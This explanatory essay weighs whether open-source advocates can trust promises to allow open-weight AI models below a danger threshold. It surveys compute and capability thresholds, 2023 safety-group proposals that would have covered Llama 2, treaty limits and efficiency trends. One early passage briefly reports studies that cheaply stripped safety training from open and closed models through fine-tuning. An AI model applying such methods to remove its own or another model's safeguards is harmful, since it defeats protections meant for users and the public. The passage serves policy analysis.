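# Whether open-source advocates can trust promises to allow open AI models below a danger threshold

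## What is being offered, and why it is doubted

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. People often call such models open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate because most of their developers keep the training data and training code private. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight.

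Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should restrict the release of open AI models. Many advocates of AI safety hold a middle position called conditional openness. Under it, developers may publish the weights of models below a stated level of danger but should keep the weights of models above it private. Open-source advocates often reply that the stated level will not hold, because whoever administers the restriction could later lower it, redefine it, or restrict open models for some other reason. In their view, the offer's value depends on how likely it is to be kept.

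### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every user at once, or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control over the copies other people run. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which stops casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, a motivated person can still get a copy that someone else stored or rehosted. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

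Published weights also make safeguards easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects some of the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues subverted a model's safety training with only about a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues also stripped the protections from a closed model through its provider's own fine-tuning service, though a provider can close such a service afterwards.

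A government cannot recall the copies of a model once it is released, so a developer or regulator can stop a dangerous release only beforehand. That is why people want a threshold set in advance. It also limits what a later rule can do about a model that is already out. A government can still forbid the developer to publish the next version, order hosting sites to take the model down, and bar companies from using it. For a developer who depends on customers or contributors, those restrictions may be most of what matters.

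### Where the line can go

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A capability threshold is a set level of ability shown in tests, such as being able to give real help with a biological attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares both with a third kind, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Aviation has such limits. In the United States, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

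They rank the possible bases for a threshold by how closely each tracks the danger. Training computation is easy to measure and forecast, but they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. Capabilities are a better proxy. Risk estimates would be the ideal basis, but for AI they are still too unreliable to rely on alone.

Someone who distrusts the regulator would probably rank the three the other way round. A count of operations leaves fairly little to argue about, but a capability test leaves plenty of room for dispute over which tasks to set, how hard the testers should try, and how much help counts as "real" help. An estimate of risk leaves even more. Thresholds that track danger better require more judgement from whoever applies them, and open-source advocates are being asked to trust that judgement.

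Tests of an open-weight model also have to account for how other people will modify and use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists testing for worst-case misuse before release as a priority, including deliberately retraining the model for harm. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the models adversarially, reported that the altered versions did not reach its high capability thresholds, and published the weights. This was conditional openness in practice, and OpenAI itself judged whether the condition was met.

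The promise varies in strength. In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It also wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness adds risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from a presumption against release and would have developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks effectively.

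Neither position would oblige anyone to publish a model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank outside the safety movement, proposes such an obligation. Laboratories would receive antitrust protection for cooperating on security, and in exchange would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

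### Neither side is a single body

The offer comes from laboratories that sell access to closed models, academic and policy institutes, and campaigners who want development to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, has proposed airstrikes on data centres that defy a limit on training. A laboratory that offers to leave smaller models alone cannot make that offer on his behalf, and a sceptic has some reason to ask whether the laboratory or Yudkowsky will be advising the government in five years.

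The open side is at least as mixed. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might act against Chinese open models, a group of companies wrote a letter to policymakers, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. They include Nous Research, Mozilla and EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer research collective, as well as the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms, which leaves room for some restriction later.

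Several organisations belong to both parties. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed and signed the letter for open weights a few days late. The software developer Simon Willison noted that, in the same week, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki was among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a different letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

### Three reasons for saying no

Conditional openness most directly invites the objection that future thresholds can't be trusted. A critic may agree that some models are too dangerous to publish, and even that today's threshold is sensible, but still reject the offer because she expects the threshold to move. Official caution about restricting models can feed this distrust as easily as official zeal. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights,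 and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and to act as capabilities grew. A safety advocate can read this as restraint, but a distrustful developer will read the word "yet" as a sign that restrictions may come later.

Other critics would refuse a threshold that they knew would never move. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, gives the fullest version of this. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote the essay as a critical review of a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

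- A general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, in that no one can guarantee that it will never serve a harmful purpose.
- A rule that demands such a guarantee therefore ends in forbidding the public to hold the model at all. People get a narrow service, and the company keeps the full version.
- Whoever has the full version is far more powerful than whoever has the service. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to train, steal or extort a full copy, or will seek a post in the companies and agencies that control one.
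- The restriction then fails to stop dangerous people and succeeds in disarming everyone else. A licensing board that decided who could build the best models might be the most powerful group in the world.

Howard proposes that governments regulate how AI models are used rather than how they are developed. Anyone who does harm with a model would be liable for it, anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would secure dangerous equipment. He accepts that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks policing the world's computers would be a much bigger one.

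Howard's objection gets stronger as models get stronger. If AI levels off, he writes, the proposed rules would be unnecessary but tolerable. They become intolerable if AI turns out to be the most powerful technology in history, which is the case they are meant for. Conditional openness would allow open models below the danger threshold in return for restricting them above it. Howard opposes the restriction itself, so a promise not to move the threshold does not answer his objection.

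Parts of Howard's essay are out of date. He argued that there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected. But his argument about concentrated power does not depend on slow progress. His argument for relying on liability is weaker. Liability works when the authorities can find the culprit and a court can repair the damage. Neither is assured when anyone can run a modified model in private, and no court could repair the damage from an engineered pandemic.

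Another objection on principle is based on free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing scheme should carry First Amendment protections either way. Someone who is sure that weights are speech could reject a licensing threshold of 10^26 FLOP as firmly as one of 10^20.

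Some companies also have a financial interest in open models. Chip makers sell to everyone who runs a model, and companies that build on open models save what a closed provider would charge them. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported in December 2026 that the Business Software Alliance was pressing for continued access to open models, citing lower costs among the benefits. These companies lose some of these sales or savings under any threshold that restricts open models in practice, even if the government keeps to it honestly.

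Critics make the same charge against the other side. The Next Web observed in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* that the leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model, and his headline accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. These are grounds for distrust, because if the party offering the threshold would profit from a lower one, it is reasonable to expect pressure to lower it.

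A more credible promise can address only the distrust. It gives Howard nothing he wants, and it does not change what a chip maker earns. Many people hold two or three of these objections, so a better promise might remove one without changing their conclusion.

### Five ways a threshold can fail to protect

Suppose a small company publishes the weights of a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, half the limit of 10^26 FLOP above which the law applies. Safety advocates have assured the company that models like this one are not their concern. That assurance could fail in five ways.

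1. Someone changes the number. The legislature lowers the line to 10^25, or an agency does so with delegated power, meaning authority that the legislature has given it to alter part of the law. The model, unchanged, is now at five times the limit. The quarrel over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was partly about who would hold this power. Nor is 10^25 a far-fetched figure. It is the European line, and Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, proposes it for developers that also have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The small company would escape that proposal because of its size, for as long as the money tests stayed in place.

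2. The number stays, and officials reinterpret what it counts. The company used distillation, which means that it trained its model partly on the outputs of a larger one. An agency decides that the larger model's training belongs in the total. If that took 8×10^25 FLOP, the sum is 1.3×10^26 and the company is over the line. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no standardised way of measuring compute exists, so a dispute of this kind need not involve bad faith. A capability threshold gives officials more room still.

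3. Technology moves while the number stays. The published model will always have taken 5×10^25 FLOP, so the fixed line never reaches it. It reaches the successor. Computing gets cheaper, the company trains its next model with four times as much, like everybody else, and at 2×10^26 FLOP a by then ordinary model needs permission. Meanwhile algorithmic efficiency improves, so that developers need less computation for a given capability, and a new model at 5×10^25 can do what once took more than 10^26. The line now lets through what its authors meant to stop, and officials have an honest argument for lowering it.

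4. A new reason for restriction replaces the old one. The legislators who chose 10^26 were thinking of biological and cyber attacks. Their successors worry about copying from American laboratories, and they restrict models distilled from closed ones without permission. The company's model is one of those, whatever its FLOP count. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, reported that the Trump administration had weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories on similar grounds.

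5. Officials act under a power that has no threshold. A department tells its contractors to stop using the model, or tells cloud companies to stop hosting it, and cites a general authority over procurement or national security. The 10^26 law is still in force, no one has amended it, and it makes no difference.

Some of these moves would be a betrayal, but a conscientious regulator ought to make others. In its framework, Anthropic openly expects that the computation needed for dangerous models may fall, that a capability threshold may then make sense, and that the set of covered risks may need adjusting. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) has a section on why, when and how to update thresholds. Raman and her co-authors advise wide safety margins and erring on the side of safety. Their list of intolerable risks also grew. The November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities,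 and the February 2025 version adds discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They made the change after consultation, explained it, and had never promised a fixed list, but a developer who had planned around the shorter list would still have been unprepared.

The five also call for different protections. A clause forbidding anyone to lower the 10^26 figure would protect the company from a change in the number, and a tight definition of training compute would protect it from a new way of counting. Freezing the figure would worsen the mismatch with technology. Neither clause would help against a distillation rule or an order to contractors, because those don't require changing the threshold.

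## Early proposals that would have covered models already released

A threshold that never changes can still restrict open-source developers if it is set below the models they already use. In 2023, several AI safety organisations proposed legal definitions of powerful or "frontier" AI that would have covered open-weight models already in use, chiefly Llama 2, which Meta released that July.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn collected these proposals in a January 2024 essay called *Many AI Safety Orgs Have Tried to Criminalize Currently-Existing Open-Source AI*. The essay argues that many organisations and individuals had advocated rules that would have outlawed the open release of models that already existed, and that even more had pushed for rules that would hold open models at about their current level. 1a3orn therefore rejects as false a reassurance that users of open models often hear, that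 almost nobody wants to ban the kind of model they use and that safety organisations only want to restrict a handful of future ones.

### What the organisations proposed

The table below lists the proposals that name some kind of threshold. Several use MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, as a rough measure of capability. One counts training tokens, the short pieces of text (about a word each) that a model learns from. Most of the figures come from 1a3orn's quotations, and the August 2023 entry comes from the public discussion of the Center for AI Policy's launch. The last column compares models with compute thresholds using a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, which puts the largest Llama 2 model at about 8×10^23 FLOP.

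| Organisation | Line | What would apply above it | Open models over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Any of 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion parameters, or 70% on MMLU | A licence, and duties that 1a3orn thinks no open release could meet | Llama 2 13B and 70B |
| Center for AI Policy, August 2023 | Any of several measures, including 1 trillion training tokens and 70% on MMLU | A federal licence | All of Llama 2; Falcon, MPT, StarCoder and others |
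| Center for AI Policy, by January 2024 | 3×10^24 FLOP or 85% on MMLU | No open release | Falcon 180B |
| The Future Society, September 2023 | 10^23 FLOP or 68% on MMLU | Constant monitoring, and the ability to withdraw a deployed model | Llama 2 13B and 70B |
| SaferAI (its chief executive) | Roughly the level of Llama 1 | None stated; he was "fine" with open models up to there | Llama 2 70B |
| PauseAI | "e.g. 1 billion parameters" | Approval before training | Nearly every open language model |
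| StopAI | 10^23 FLOP | No training at all | Llama 2 13B and 70B |

The Center for AI Safety is the research and advocacy group that gathered signatures for a well-known one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It submitted its proposed rules to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which in 2024 advised against restricting open weights for the time being. The group's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* describes the submission as one of several that supported licensing for frontier systems. The group wanted its compute threshold updated as algorithms improved, which, as 1a3orn notes, means lowering it.

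In most entries, 1a3orn infers the ban on open release from the duties a proposal would impose. The inference is sound for The Future Society, a think tank that advises on European and American policy. It wanted providers to be able to roll back or shut down models they had already deployed, which is impossible once other people have copied the weights.

Both organisations thought their proposals were narrow. The Center for AI Safety wrote that its rules would "only regulate a small fraction of the overall AI development ecosystem". The Future Society's summary of its own proposal, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), put about 10 providers in the strictest tier and more than 400 providers of generative AI systems in the loosest. But a rule that applies to few companies can still take something away from a great many people. If Meta was one of the 10, as the figures that 1a3orn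 quotes imply, a duty on Meta would also have affected everyone who built on Llama. A critic of the Center for AI Policy searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2" that summer and found 3,276 models.

### Where the inventory overstates its case

The title overstates the evidence, since none of the passages that 1a3orn quotes mentions a criminal penalty. They propose licences, approvals, monitoring duties and, in StopAI's case, an end to large training runs. A developer who broke such a law might well be prosecuted, depending on how the legislature enforced it, but the proposals don't settle that.

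The compute thresholds would have missed the smallest Llama 2 model. The 7-billion-parameter version took about 8×10^22 FLOP to train, a little under the 10^23 line that three of the organisations chose. The larger versions were over the line, so the main charge stands. But the smallest version was the easiest for hobbyists to run on a home computer, so people with modest machines would have kept access to more than the essay suggests.

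Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the non-profit Palisade Research, publicly called for government action "asap" to prevent the release of Llama 2. He thought the model more likely to do over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. His appeal is the most direct attack on an existing open model in the collection, but it was not a draft rule and set no threshold that anyone could later move or keep. The StopAI entry has a different weakness as evidence of hostility to openness, because StopAI would also have forbidden closed models of the same size.

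1a3orn also left out the part of the Center for AI Policy's story that matters most to whether open-source advocates can believe a promise about thresholds.

### How one organisation changed its line

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, announced itself on 28 August 2023. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, Larsen (2023) wrote that it aimed to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. The group proposed a new federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor hardware, and be able to shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would face strict liability for extreme harms, so they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

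When readers asked why the line was at 70% on MMLU, the Center for AI Policy explained that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9%. It saw little point in regulating anything weaker, because anyone who wanted such a model could already use Llama 2, but it thought a stronger model might plausibly be developed into something dangerous.

Readers then pointed out that the test score was only one of the triggers. Meta had trained every version of Llama 2 on more than a trillion tokens, so the training data threshold would have covered them all, including the small version that a compute threshold of 10^23 would have exempted. One critic also listed Falcon, MPT, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder, and asked whether the organisation had done any research before claiming that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers.

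In response, the organisation dropped the data measure, promised to exempt existing open models, and said it planned a tiered system requiring only a report for models in the lower tiers. Its draft already had a fast-track exemption for clearly harmless models. The organisation also reworded the disputed claim to say that only a few laboratories "and people working with their models" would be regulated. Critics thought this still understated the effect, since the people working with Meta's models were the open-source community.

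The Center for AI Policy kept raising its threshold. By January 2024, according to 1a3orn, it was discussing 3×10^24 FLOP or 85% on MMLU. That would have covered Falcon 180B, an existing open model, although an American law might not have applied to it because an institute in the United Arab Emirates had released it. In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) published model legislation that exempted any developer spending less than $1 billion on training. This probably left out every open-weight developer at the time except the largest, such as Meta.

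Open-source advocates fear changes in the opposite direction. These changes were also easy to make, because no legislature had adopted the earlier figures. The organisation's April 2024 bill had no congressional sponsors when it appeared, according to press coverage quoted in a forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The revisions show that an advocacy group listened to criticism of its drafts, but they don't show what an agency would do with a threshold already in law and a mandate to prevent catastrophe.

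The organisation's 2023 exemption would have left Llama 2 alone but stopped anyone from openly releasing a better model. The organisation said it considered open release of the frontier models of the time dangerous and wanted to prevent "future extensions of the bar". Under such a rule, a developer could keep today's model, but it would become more outdated every month.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

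Some advocates want an international agreement to halt or tightly control the training of advanced AI, and their lines are mostly lower than those in national laws. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023. Against the 10^25 FLOP of the EU's AI Act and the 10^26 of SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order, they found these figures:

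- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10^21 FLOP in 2023, with the parties to meet at least once a year in Geneva to review it.
- Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation has 10^23 FLOP. Above that, only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and above 2.5×10^25 nobody could.
- Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP in 2023, as part of a scheme to certify countries' oversight of civilian AI. Theirs is not a proposal for a halt.
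- PauseAI proposed 10^25 FLOP in 2024, alongside a measure of parameters and another for models expected to be more capable than GPT-4.

The lowest figure is about a hundredth of the computation that the Center for AI Safety gave for GPT-3, a model from 2020. It would have covered practically every useful open language model of 2023, including all of Llama 2. Bilge's figure of 10^23 would have covered the two larger Llama 2 models. A threshold of 10^24 would have excluded those two but still covered Falcon 180B, at nearly 4×10^24. Open models had passed PauseAI's 10^25 by June 2024, when Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, which used about 1.8×10^25 by the same estimate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B followed in July at about 3.8×10^25. It would also have exceeded Bilge's absolute limit, so his treaty would have barred even the joint laboratory from training it.

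PauseAI seems to have loosened its position considerably. A model with 1 billion parameters, the example 1a3orn quoted, would take about 6×10^21 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens, and 10^25 FLOP is more than a thousand times that. The loosening may be smaller than these two numbers suggest, though, because PauseAI kept a measure of parameters in its proposal.

The limits in these draft treaties apply to training, so they would bind OpenAI as much as a volunteer collective and do not single out open models. They are low partly because better algorithms will get more out of the same computation. The drafts also did not offer conditional openness in the sense that a company such as Anthropic does. Still, they show a developer of open models that some safety advocates wanted to stop models like hers at the training stage, and published the computation limit they would use.

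### Whether the concern was only ever about future models

Safety advocates often reply that no serious person thought current models could cause a catastrophe, and that critics attack a position nobody holds. Much of what the organisations wrote supports the first claim. The Center for AI Policy thought the models that existed then probably could not cause a catastrophe. Larsen's *NAIAC Public Comment*, the Center's submission to a federal advisory committee, discussed how much time remained before AI systems would develop extremely dangerous capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a response to the government's questions on open weights, mainly addresses powerful autonomous systems and the loss of human control over them. Ladish's estimate for Llama 2 is an exception, though it concerned money rather than extinction.

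The Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and, in its first draft, the Center for AI Policy all proposed rules that covered the models of the day. Although these organisations feared future models, their definitions also included existing ones. The second claim that usually comes with the reply, that nobody proposed such rules, is therefore false.

The early proposals set their thresholds below the point of danger partly because a developer cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. A definition that is sure to include every dangerous model will therefore include many harmless ones. The Center for AI Policy called its line "deliberately set well before catastrophe" and distinguished between the models the government would have authority over and the smaller number it would actually restrict. It also worried that if governments stopped frontier development,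 someone could continue from the best open model. By that reasoning, even a harmless open model is a risk because it gives others a more advanced starting point.

The distinction between authority and restriction requires a great deal of trust from the people inside the margin. They would need permission for a model that everyone agrees is safe, and would have to trust that officials would normally grant it. One critic in the launch discussion predicted that an agency with thousands of such requests would either become an invasive nuisance that everyone despised or approve everything without looking, or possibly do both. Either outcome would also be bad for safety, because the agency would have less attention and public support left for the few models that mattered.

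If worry about the best open model always keeps the danger threshold just above what is already public, a promise to allow models below it only lets open models stay as good as they are now. Another participant suggested defining the threshold as a percentage of the state of the art, so that it would rise with the frontier and not cover ordinary open models. That would have exempted most of them in 2023. But it would also let open models become dangerous as long as closed ones stayed further ahead, which is presumably why someone worried about absolute capability would reject it.

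### What the proposals show about other advocates

1a3orn's essay lists only some offenders, so it cannot show what share of safety advocates held these views. 1a3orn says that not all of them did, and that at least a handful of people in some organisations considered open models vital to safety research. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written from inside the movement in August 2026, reports that most safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral and that the author knows of none that makes restricting open weights a central part of its activism. A few have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they describe this effect as collateral damage.

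This is somewhat reassuring about motives but less so about results, because damage to open models matters even when it is unintended. The essay urges advocates to admit that damage rather than cover it up.

A sceptic has better grounds for concern in the way laws get made. No single party speaks for the safety movement, and the people who write a bill are seldom the only ones who shape it. SIIA's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024) asked Congress to finish work on bipartisan AI bills that committees had already approved. Its signatories that November included the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Catholic lobby and a software trade association. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* also praised a bill from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues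 that would create an AI safety office in the Department of Commerce. Signing a letter does not commit a trade association to its co-signatories' views on Llama 2, but it does mean that a group which once wanted a low threshold may take part, with allies, when someone proposes to change a higher one.

In *TFS supports the approval of the AI Act*, The Future Society later endorsed a European law with a compute threshold a hundred times higher than the 10^23 that 1a3orn attributes to it. That looks like compromise, but the statement also praised the Act for establishing an AI Office that can adapt policy as technology advances, and a wary developer may see this as a way to lower the threshold later. Nothing in the statement suggests that The Future Society planned to push for that. The developer could still worry that someone who prefers the lower threshold will be giving advice when the rules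 are reviewed.

### Whether the proposals organised the opposition

Some people within the safety movement argue that these early proposals did lasting harm to their own cause. They say many people in Silicon Valley disliked AI regulation in principle but might not have acted on that dislike if the proposals against open source hadn't given them something specific to oppose. Effective accelerationism, which began largely as anonymous online enthusiasm for rapid technological progress, became a political force, and some of its supporters adapted the libertarian "come and take it" flag to refer to their graphics processors. These critics conclude that advocates who mainly fear the large laboratories should leave open models alone, even if that leaves some risk uncovered.

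The obvious objection is that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible would have fought any serious regulation, whatever it did about open weights, and that the opposition would have found funding without Llama users. Those who make the original argument concede that they rely mostly on personal impressions.

Some written evidence supports them, however. 1a3orn's inventory ends by calling on the open-source movement to organise, saying it was "far behind" these groups and needed to "get its legislative act together". 1a3orn also proposed calling its opponents the "anti-open source" movement instead of the AI safety movement. That argument depended on quoting thresholds and model names, which the safety organisations had supplied.

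The proposals also lost the movement some goodwill within its own community. In the forum discussion of the Center for AI Policy's launch, one longtime participant complained that advocates mentioned the side effects of their policies almost solely to play them down. This person wanted to be able to read a proposal from an organisation in the community without automatically expecting it to hide something. The center had by then corrected its claim about who would be affected, but only after readers had checked it against the models they were using.

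## What technical progress does to a fixed compute threshold

Some of the 2023 proposals set their thresholds below models that people were already using. A fixed threshold set well above those models has a different problem, because training keeps changing. Larger training runs are a reason to raise it, and more efficient training is a reason to lower it. An official who wants to move it either way can therefore usually find a sound technical argument, and developers of open models have to work out whether that argument is the official's real reason.

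### More models cross the line each year

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became the first model whose training passed 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed that figure, and two had passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these counts would grow by the end of 2028. They used a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and worked down from the world's total supply of AI computation to individual models:

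1. They project the computation that will go to all AI work, including running models as well as training them. The database showed training computation growing 6.3 times a year between 2017 and 2023, while another analysis expected total AI computation to grow 3.4 times a year. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assume that 40% of this computation will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
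3. They estimate the largest training run of each year, allowing it between 5% and 50% of that year's training computation.
4. They divide the year's training computation among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of it, and models in the next tenfold band took about 9%.
5. They fill each band with randomly sized models until its computation runs out, and count the models above each threshold. They do this 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

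The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals for 2028.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

As a check, Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the true counts fell within its 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and some of the intervals were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the true count was 54. The level of a threshold also greatly affects how many models it covers. A threshold of 10^23, which several safety organisations proposed that year, would have covered 54 notable models, compared with four at 10^25.

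The forecasts are probably too low as counts of all models, since the database includes only notable ones. They may be too high for any one law, because some of the models will never be offered in the country that passed it. A large laboratory may also release several models in a year, so 165 models could come from fewer than 165 developers, but the regulator would still have far more work than when the threshold was set.

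Kumar and Manning write that governments can respond either by hiring more staff and lightening the duties on less risky models, or by taking some models out of scope. Open-source developers would usually prefer the second option, which has some support in Europe. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

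Whether raising the threshold is safe depends on the reason for raising it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, distinguishes two reasons. The first is to spare small developers. As chips get cheaper, universities and start-ups can afford training runs that only the largest companies could afford before, and the rules become a burden on them. But a cheaper chip does not change what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, so a regulator who raises the threshold for this reason accepts more risk. The second is that regulators have learned more about the models. They cover many models only because those models might be dangerous, and if testing shows that models of a given size are harmless, the threshold can go up without adding risk. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise over time for this second reason.

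### The same ability takes less computation each year

If better training methods, such as cleaner data and more efficient designs, divide the computation needed for a given ability by a constant factor g each year, then after t years the requirement is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the computation the ability takes today. If g is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take a third of that next year and a ninth the year after.

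*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and uses four values from that range, including both ends. The last column gives the number of Nvidia A100 chips, introduced in 2020, that could do the two-year amount in a week at their rated top speed. Doing the original 10^26 FLOP in a week at that speed would take about 530,000 of these chips. Real training runs are slower.

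| g | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | Time to fall tenfold | A100 chips for one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months | 59,000 |
| 6 | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months | 15,000 |
| 16 | 6.3×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 | 10 months | 2,100 |
| 60 | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^22 | 7 months | 150 |

After two years at the slowest rate, the compute requirement falls from the old American threshold almost to the European one. At g = 16, it falls to about half of what Meta used for the largest Llama 2 model, and at g = 60, to about a third of what it used for the smallest. The two-year results differ by a factor of 400, so a policy that makes sense at one end of the range could be absurd at the other.

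The formula applies only to newly trained models. Better training methods developed since 2023 have not made Llama 2 more capable. If a regulator lowered the threshold to account for more efficient training and applied the new number to every model, it would restrict old models that are no more dangerous than before. The regulator should instead hold each model to the threshold in force when it was trained.

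### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers usually estimate g by choosing a level of performance, finding the least computation that reached it at different dates, and fitting a rate to the decline. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects some older results. One study found that by 2019 developers needed 97.7% less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This is a 43-fold fall over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later study of image classification, with data up to 2022, found that the computation required halved every nine months, which is about a 2.5-fold fall each year.

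Training the language model GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Some of that saving came from cheaper hardware. If chips gave twice as much computation per dollar over the two years, which was about the usual rate, then better methods cut the computation needed by the remaining factor of five, or roughly 2.2 times a year. This estimate is weak evidence because it relies on Mosaic's claim about its own product.

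All three figures are below Barnett's range. They come from earlier years and mostly from simpler tasks, but much of the spread among estimates could also come from differences in what was measured.

One such choice is how to measure performance. A researcher can measure how much computation a model needs to predict the next word of a text equally well, or to get the same score on an exam. These amounts can fall at very different rates, because developers can train a model specifically for the skills the exam tests. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reports that the best average score on one public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in about two years. A researcher who used those scores would find rapid progress, but some of it might not carry over to designing a pathogen or attacking a power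 grid.

Estimates of progress also depend on which computation is included. Fine-tuning and similar steps after the main training run usually add only about 1% to the total. But *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that improvements made after that run can be worth as much as multiplying its computation by 5 to 20. If the main run became three times more efficient in a year when developers also discovered a post-training method worth 20 times more computation, someone who compared finished models but counted only the main run's computation would report a 60-fold gain. Someone who studied the main run alone would report a threefold gain. Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small model that learned from a large one seems to have needed very little computation if the large one's training is left out.

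When setting a threshold years ahead, how long a rate of progress lasts matters as much as how high it is. A single breakthrough may make one year's gain enormous without being repeated. If a 60-fold year is followed by a threefold year, the two-year gain is 180-fold, and the compute requirement falls from 10^26 to about 5.6×10^23 FLOP. Two 60-fold years would lower it to about 2.8×10^22 FLOP.

### The argument for lowering the threshold

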